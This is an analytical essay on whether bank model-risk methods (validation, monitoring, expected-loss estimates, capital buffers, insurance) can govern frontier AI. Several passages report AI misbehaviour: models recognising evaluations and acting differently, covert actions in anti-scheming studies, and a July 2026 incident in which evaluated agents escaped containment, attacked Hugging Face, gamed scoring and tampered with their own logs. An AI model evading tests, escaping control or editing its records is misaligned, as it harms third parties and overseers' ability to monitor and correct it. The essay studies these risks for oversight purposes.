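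In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUC of 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. The models tested are now old, and newer ones can probably do better.

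Models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models to stop taking covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. In OpenAI's o3, the rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions. They could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

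Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because its engineers had written software that recognised the test and ran the engine more cleanly. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, so there may be no such instruction for investigators to find.

Independent validation, the control that banks value most, does little to solve this problem, because a model can detect an independent validator's test as easily as a developer's. Testing extreme inputs could make the problem worse, because unusual situations look artificial. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help either.

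Checks on real use are more promising. If a bank reviews a random sample of an assistant's ordinary work, nothing in the model's input indicates which answers will be checked. The bank can also add invented cases to the normal flow of work, if they are realistic enough. Both methods are forms of what validators call ongoing monitoring. However, any harm in the sampled work has already happened by the time the bank reviews it, which may be acceptable for a badly drafted letter but not for a large payment.

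### The July 2026 incident

Validators usually assume that a test is safe to run. If the card model fails a back-test, it produces wrong numbers, but no applicant loses a loan. In July 2026, a test of AI agents harmed another company.

OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking skills when agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI didn't realise its agents were responsible until about a week later. Its monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and the models lacked the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public products.

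The incident provides little evidence about whether models can tell tests from real use. The agents were openly working on a set of cybersecurity problems, and their written reasoning was mostly about how the scoring worked and how to trick it.

Requiring a bank to validate a model before using it would not have prevented the attack, which happened at the stage when validation takes place. An inventory might not have helped either. SR 11-7 called for an inventory to include models under development only if the bank intended to use them, and the model that led the attack was an internal research prototype.

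Isolating the agents from the internet would have been the most direct protection, and OpenAI has said it is strengthening that isolation. In a bank, validators would rarely be responsible for this. ProSight found that 78 per cent of institutions made their IT or information security teams responsible for cybersecurity risk. This supports Hsu's argument about categories, since a bank that treated an agent only as a model might leave out the people who know most about containing it.

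Faster monitoring could have limited the damage, but it would have needed records that the agents couldn't change. Forlini reports that the agents tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Change control is a useful start, but the people writing its rules in 2011 didn't have to consider whether the model itself might edit the record.

### Bank controls on language models

Defenders of bank methods can accept all of this and still argue that most of the controls carry over. An inventory is as useful for language models as for credit scores. A bank can control changes to prompts and limit what an assistant may do. *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?* reports that Sharma, the Citigroup model risk specialist, proposes going further by classifying both a generative AI system and each application built on it as models, and validating them before use.

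Sharma accepts that general-purpose models are difficult to validate in the traditional sense. He wants validation to find the weaknesses of each application so that other controls, such as a library of approved prompts, can deal with them. If staff can ask an assistant only to summarise a complaint in a set form, it has a stated purpose again, and validators can test it against that purpose. But staff lose much of the flexibility that made the tool attractive. Sharma bases his recommendations partly on tests whose results remain confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the recommendations work.

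Some leading banks also run a second AI model alongside the first and compare the answers, according to Hsu's essay for the Systemic Risk Centre. Bankers call this "champion-challenger". Suppose models from two vendors summarise the same customer complaints. If only one summary of a complaint mentions fraud, a member of staff reads the original. This can catch invented facts, and it can reveal a sudden change by one vendor, since the other is unlikely to make the same change at the same time.

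The value of the second model depends on whether it makes different mistakes. If each model misses 5 per cent of the complaints that mention fraud, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same 0.25 per cent. If the second model misses half of the complaints that the first one misses, that share rises to 2.5 per cent. Models that learned from similar text, and from people with similar preferences, may well make the same mistakes. The Federal Reserve and OCC warned of a version of this problem in 2011, saying that agreement between a model and its benchmark could give a bank a "false degree of comfort".

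Banks already use several of these controls on language models, but not consistently. In ProSight's 2026 survey, 59 per cent of respondents said their institutions kept AI systems in a separate inventory from other models, up from 14 per cent a year earlier. This resembles Hsu's third option, a separate framework for AI. But 42 per cent said they never validated the AI in that inventory, and another 38 per cent did so only sometimes. When institutions classified an AI system as a model, 87 per cent validated it at least sometimes.

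The label may not be the only reason for this difference. Banks probably reserve the word "model" for riskier systems, such as machine learning that scores borrowers, and list chatbots elsewhere. Still, a bank that sets up a separate inventory because it considers AI special may end up checking it less. The survey also found that 44 per cent of respondents did not monitor or test individual uses of AI. Only 11 per cent said their institutions were using agents, so banks have much less experience applying their controls to agents than to assistants.

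Vendors are another obstacle. Only 2 per cent of ProSight's respondents said vendors explained the hidden parts of their models very well or extremely well. Yet 96 per cent had not ended any vendor relationship over poor model risk management in three years. A bank can ask a large AI developer for notice of every change, but it has little power to insist unless it is prepared to leave.

Banks rely mostly on people to control AI. In the survey, 71 per cent used human review, by far the most common control, while 10 per cent measured how often a system made things up. Sharma considers human review the most important protection against invented answers. Regulators seem less sure. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally,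 have suggested that keeping people accountable overall matters more than human review.

Only one in five banks use tools to formally measure how well their reviewers check generative AI output, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Four of the six largest international banks that answered did so, with measures such as how many errors the reviewers detected. If a reviewer approves 500 summaries in a row, the model may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading. The bank can test whether the reviewer is still reading by planting a few errors in the summaries.

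## Risk estimates: can losses from frontier AI be quantified?

A bank that plants errors in AI-written summaries might find that its reviewers miss one in ten. Whether that is good enough depends on what a missed error costs. Banks are used to answering such questions in dollars, because they have records of millions of loans and know how many went bad. The worst losses people fear from frontier AI haven't happened, so nobody has such records of them.

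### Expected loss

For a loan, a bank multiplies three estimates:

*expected loss = chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default × amount owed*

Suppose a customer owes $10,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting within a year, and the bank would lose 40 per cent of the debt in a default. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.40 × $10,000, or $80, although the actual loss on this loan will be either nothing or about $4,000.

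The figure becomes useful when the bank has many such loans. With 100,000 of them, it should expect about 2,000 defaults and a loss of $8 million. If defaults were independent, the loss would fall between about $7.7 million and $8.3 million in 95 years out of 100. The bank can charge each customer enough interest to cover the $80 and treat the loss as a cost of doing business.

But if a recession doubled the default rate, the loss would double to $16 million. Banks therefore also hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses larger than expected.

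### Back-testing a loss limit

Banks set trading limits using value at risk, the measure that JPMorgan got wrong in 2012. A trading desk with a 99 per cent daily limit should lose more than the limit on only one day in 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce about 2.5 breaches a year.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, turned this into a test in 1996. Supervisors start asking questions when a bank has five breaches in 250 days, and at ten they presume that the model is faulty. If breaches are independent, an accurate model will reach five in about 11 per cent of years. A model with three times as many breaches as it should will reach five in about 87 per cent of years, so supervisors are unlikely to miss it for long. But the test only counts breaches, so a loss that exceeds the limit by a dollar counts the same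 as one that exceeds it by a billion.

Both methods need many similar events. Without them, the bank can't estimate how often such events happen or check its estimates. The methods also need losses measured in money, so that the bank can add them up. They work best when the bank bears the losses itself, because it then records them carefully and has a reason to want an honest estimate.

Some uses of AI meet these conditions. Suppose a bank uses a language model to answer 100,000 customer emails a month. Staff check a sample and find that 1 per cent of the answers are wrong and that correcting each one costs $30 on average. The expected loss is $30,000 a month. The bank bears this loss and can check the estimate against next month's emails.

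Severe harms from frontier models, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a pathogen designed with AI help, would be rare, and one would be little help in estimating losses from another. Some of the losses would be deaths. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 avoids converting deaths into money by setting two thresholds for catastrophic risk: more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Most of the victims would also have no connection with the developer, whose own accounts might show only a small part of the harm.

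### Three million clean tests

A developer could try to make up for the missing records by testing. Suppose it sends a model 300 independent dangerous requests and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 refusals in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, but it can't support a much lower limit at that confidence without more tests.

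As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on a model's failure rate is three divided by the number of tests, if none fail. To show that a model fails less than once in a million requests, a developer needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, it needs about 4.7 million in total. Even a model that passed might cause harm regularly, because one failure in a million would mean about one a week if people sent it a million dangerous requests a week.

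Software can send three million short prompts fairly easily. Agents are harder to test because a realistic task may take them an hour or more. Three million one-hour tests, run 1,000 at a time, would take 125 days, and by then the developer would probably have released another model.

The arithmetic also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of the same ten requests amount to far fewer than 300 independent tests, and a model that detects a test may behave better than usual. Attackers also don't choose their requests at random. They keep trying until something works and then share it, so a method that would almost never appear in a random sample may become the most common one within days.

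Aviation has the same difficulty with rare failures. To show that an aircraft has less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without one. Engineers therefore estimate the risk of an accident step by step, using smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. Jackson and colleagues trace the large-scale use of this method to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. The method works best when engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model.

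### The cost of ransomware

SaferAI has tried the engineers' approach on cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage.

One of the nine concerns criminal groups that use ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. They steal a company's data, encrypt its computers and demand payment. Without help from AI, the estimate is:

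*10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year*

This is the bank's expected-loss formula, applied to attacks instead of loans. The 6.4 per cent comes from multiplying the chances of completing each step, such as 65 per cent for spreading through the victim's network and 80 per cent for encrypting the files and disabling the backups. About $650,000 of the $0.8 million is the cost of recovery. The rest is the average ransom, $550,000, multiplied by the share of victims who pay, 30 per cent.

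Murray and colleagues checked whether the result was plausible. It implies that each ten-person group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. If all similar criminals earned as much, the worldwide total would be about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that tracks cryptocurrency payments, put the total for 2024 at $813 million. This comparison would have revealed an error of a factor of 100, but it isn't a proper back-test because the researchers had used some of Chainalysis's other figures to build the model.

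The effect of AI is much harder to estimate. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated how each number would change if criminals had an AI model that could solve a particular task from one of two tests of hacking skill. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and revised them. The researchers then used Monte Carlo simulation, which repeated the multiplication many times with values drawn from those ranges, to produce a range for the total.

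This took so much of the experts' time that they covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. On the ransomware scenario, the AI's estimates of probabilities were close to the human experts', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences compounded when the estimates were multiplied together, and in some comparisons the human experts' estimate of the added risk was more than ten times the AI's.

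In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of autumn 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, it appeared to reduce the damage. Claude's explanation was that the tools of the time might hinder a skilled attacker. But its ranges were also narrower than those for attacks without AI, which lowered the average by cutting off the most expensive outcomes. A validator would want that fixed before anyone relied on the totals, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

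Errors in a model like this multiply, so if each of the four estimates might be off by a factor of two, the total might be off by a factor of 16. Some of the errors are in a known direction. The researchers left out any improvement in companies' defences and assumed that criminals could get round an AI model's safeguards, both of which would tend to make the estimates too high. They also left out new kinds of attack and thought that their experts had probably not allowed enough for rare disasters, which would tend to make the estimates too low. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would not have fitted any of the nine scenarios, because they all begin with a person who wants to attack somebody.

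### Risk models without outcomes

In a September 2026 report based on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues describe validation as one of the least developed parts of AI risk modelling. Actuaries can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the AI catastrophes that people want to model haven't occurred, and waiting for enough of them to test a model would defeat its purpose.

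Even for cyberattacks, which are common, the records are poor. Victims often don't disclose attacks, reports give different damage figures, and databases seldom record whether the attacker used AI. There may soon be no baseline for AI-assisted attacks, because most attackers will use AI for something.

The report recommends testing parts of a risk model when nobody can test the whole. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some novice hackers an AI model and compare their success with that of novices without one. They can use the result to confirm or correct one number in the risk model. They can also vary each input to see which ones affect the total most, much as bank validators do with a credit model.

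Adding detail to a risk model doesn't necessarily help. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), an earlier paper by Jackson, Raman and four others, proposes handling such links with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on its direct causes. The network can include defences as well as attacks. But if an event has ten possible causes, each present or absent, somebody has to supply up to 1,024 probabilities for it.

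The workshop favoured building several simpler models and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Two models might give very different estimates of annual damage but point to the same safeguard as the most effective. Participants also warned that many current estimates are lower bounds, since each model covers only the scenarios its builders thought of.

These criticisms carry some weight because Murray and others who had worked on the SaferAI models helped to write the report. It also means their belief that the models are worth improving is less independent than it looks.

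Developers may also have simpler reasons for not estimating risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts the field's unsolved problems into three kinds: those where scientists lack a consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but don't do it well. A developer that gives no probability for a disaster because nobody knows how to calculate one has a better excuse than a developer that hasn't tried, but an outsider reading its safety policy may be unable to tell which is the case. The EU's code of practice puts some pressure on developers by requiring "state of the art" risk modelling, but it doesn't define the term.

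Little of this work came from banks. Jackson and colleagues name five research traditions behind AI risk modelling, including nuclear safety and cybersecurity, but not banking. The closest method to a bank's is FAIR, a framework that companies use to express cyber risk as an expected yearly loss in dollars. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a way to manage cyber risk like any other business risk. The workshop arrived at some of the same principles as bank validators, such as recording a model's assumptions and not letting the same organisation both advise and audit a developer. But for independent review, the report points to software engineers' tradition of independent verification and validation, which NIST also drew on.

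### Deep uncertainty and the lesson of 2008

Critics of quantification can argue that better methods won't solve the problem. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can work out the odds, from uncertainty, where they have no basis for doing so. Researchers now speak of deep uncertainty when experts disagree about what could happen as well as how likely it is. The ransomware estimate at least started from real attacks. An estimate of the chance that people lose control of an AI system would rest on opinions about something that has never happened, even if it multiplied several of them together.

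Banks had far more data than AI developers do, and their models still failed in 2008. In August 2007, as the crisis was beginning, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, told the *Financial Times* that the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". The bank's model was probably wrong, because if market prices followed a bell curve, nobody should expect even one such day in the history of the universe.

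Rating agencies made a similar mistake with collateralised debt obligations, which are investments backed by bundles of loans, at the time often risky mortgages. Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that Standard & Poor's had estimated a 0.12 per cent chance that a AAA-rated CDO would default within five years. About 28 per cent did, more than 200 times the estimate.

The main error was underestimating how many borrowers would default together. Suppose an investment loses money only if three borrowers all default, and each has a 2 per cent chance of doing so. If they are independent, the chance of a loss is 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million. But if all three work at the same factory, which has a 1 per cent chance of closing and leaving them unable to pay, the chance of a loss is at least one in 100. That is more than 1,000 times the first figure, even though the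 2 per cent estimate for each borrower was correct.

AI developers could also wrongly assume that their safeguards fail independently, as banks can when they check one language model against another. If a model, a filter and a monitoring system each miss one dangerous request in 100, together they would miss one in a million if their failures were independent, but a well-disguised request might get past all three.

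After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators relied less on estimates of probability. In the Federal Reserve's stress tests, large banks must show they could survive a severe recession, but nobody has to estimate how likely it is. An AI developer could similarly work out what would happen if thieves copied its most capable model. It would still have to guess at the damage, but it could find out how quickly it would notice the theft and whether it could limit the harm.

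### What is wrong with "severe"

The best argument for rough numbers is that other people can dispute them. An expert who thinks criminal groups make 100 ransomware attacks a year instead of 200 can change that number, and the total falls from $102 million to $51 million. Readers can then see which assumption is in dispute and how much it affects the total. If a developer says only that a risk is "severe" but "adequately mitigated", an expert who disagrees has no number to correct. Murray and colleagues give this as one of their main reasons for publishing numbers they don't fully trust.

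Describing risk in words can hide wide disagreement. Two directors might both vote to release a model with a "low" risk of catastrophe when one means one chance in a million and the other means one in 500. If they had to write down a number, they would at least discover this before the vote.

The danger is that people will repeat the number without its caveats. The ransomware estimate depends on several pages of assumptions, but a board may see only "$102 million". JPMorgan's managers also had an explicit number, which kept them from seeing the danger.

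How much this matters depends on what people do with the estimate. A developer needs only a rough ranking to decide which safeguard to improve first. An estimate that leaves out many scenarios can also be enough to stop a release if the scenarios it includes already exceed the developer's risk limit, because the missing ones can only add to the risk. Such an estimate can't show that a release is safe, because that requires an upper bound on the risk, and at present nobody can calculate a convincing one for the worst outcomes.

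### Buffers that aren't capital

Banks don't have to predict a crisis exactly if they hold enough capital to survive it. The 100,000 loans in the earlier example are worth $1 billion. Basel III requires a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, before any additions. With a risk weight of 100 per cent, that comes to $80 million for these loans, ten times the expected loss. It would cover the loss if a fifth of the borrowers defaulted.

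Mehta, who proposed adapting Basel III to frontier AI, would calculate buffers for the models that developers use internally. Three measures determine their size. The most important is "effective compute-at-risk", a stand-in for the damage a misbehaving model could do:

*effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach*

Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the level of the industry's most autonomous or most widely used system. A model with half the maximum autonomy and a fifth of the maximum reach would have a score equal to a tenth of its training compute. If the developer connected it to twice as many systems, the score would double.

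The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, with more credit for independent testers and those with better access. Under Mehta's provisional weights, 500 hours of testing through the ordinary public interface count as much as 100 hours with full access to the model's internals. The third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Developers with riskier, less tested or less consistent models would need larger buffers.

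These buffers are audits, further testing, limits on tools, isolation from networks and slower deployment. They might prevent harm, which capital does only indirectly, by giving shareholders more to lose. But when a bank's loans go bad, its capital covers the loss and depositors keep their money. These measures can't compensate anyone for harm that has already happened, such as a hospital that has lost its records.

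The scores would also be harder to check than Basel's risk weights for banks. Supervisors can compare those weights with decades of loan losses, but no records show that a model with twice the compute-at-risk does twice the damage. Mehta points out that the Basel weights are estimates too, and that supervisors have found them useful anyway. Even with the loan records, though, some weights were badly wrong in 2008, when banks held very little capital against AAA-rated mortgage securities.

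The July incident suggests a weakness. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be confined to a test environment, so their reach and their score would both have been close to zero. Mehta anticipates this and sets a minimum reach for highly capable models, so that isolated models are never scored as harmless. But the minimum is small, and the right level would depend on how often isolation fails, another rare event that few developers have measured.

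### What insurers exclude

Insurers' business includes estimating unusual losses, and they lose their own money if they estimate wrongly. During 2026, many have decided that they prefer not to cover generative AI.

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers paid for losses involving it under those policies. In January the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that the broadest one removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. An ordinary credit-scoring model would probably fall outside this definition. Three months later, bank regulators similarly left generative AI out of their model risk guidance.

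Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that by April, five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to adopt these exclusions or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. This is a count of filing records rather than policies, so it doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were also spreading through professional liability insurance and that most clients hadn't checked their policies.

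According to Lyons, the exclusions exist because insurers have little history from which to estimate losses and because one AI error can produce thousands of claims at once. The second problem would remain even if insurers knew the odds exactly. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. It should expect to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, it will nearly always pay between $8 million and $12 million. Now suppose all the clients rent the same AI model, which has a 1 per cent chance each year of failing for everyone. The expected loss is still $10 million, but in the year the model fails, the insurer owes $1 billion.

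The exclusions are therefore weaker evidence that nobody can quantify AI losses than they first appear to be. Some insurers may have a reasonable estimate but still refuse to cover a loss that could bankrupt them. Others may be waiting for competitors to make the first mistakes.

Anthropic disclosed the same problem from the buyer's side when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* that the company said its policies might not provide "sufficient coverage" for the scale of harm, and that there might be no single insurer with the capacity to cover it. Sellers (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has promised some customers unlimited compensation for certain losses, and that its insurance did not fully pay for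 a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Lawyers list every risk they can think of in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The copyright settlement is firmer evidence that insurance can fall short, because that loss has already happened.

New kinds of insurance have been slow to fill the gap. In August, Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, found no replacement among "admitted" products, those sold by state-licensed insurers. According to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, has raised $10 million and plans to monitor all of a company's AI agents, block their bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. A firm like this would have the records to estimate losses and a strong reason to do so accurately, but $10 million would cover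 little in a year when many clients' agents failed together.

Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the US government to help create a market for AI insurance and proposes four policies. Cyber insurance offers a precedent. Lyons recalls that insurers began excluding hacking losses from ordinary policies about 20 years ago and then built a large business selling separate cover. If AI insurance develops in the same way, insurers will gradually collect the claims records they now lack. Those records will mostly concern frequent, fairly small losses, such as those from wrong advice to customers or faulty products, and will be much less help in estimating the risk of a catastrophe.
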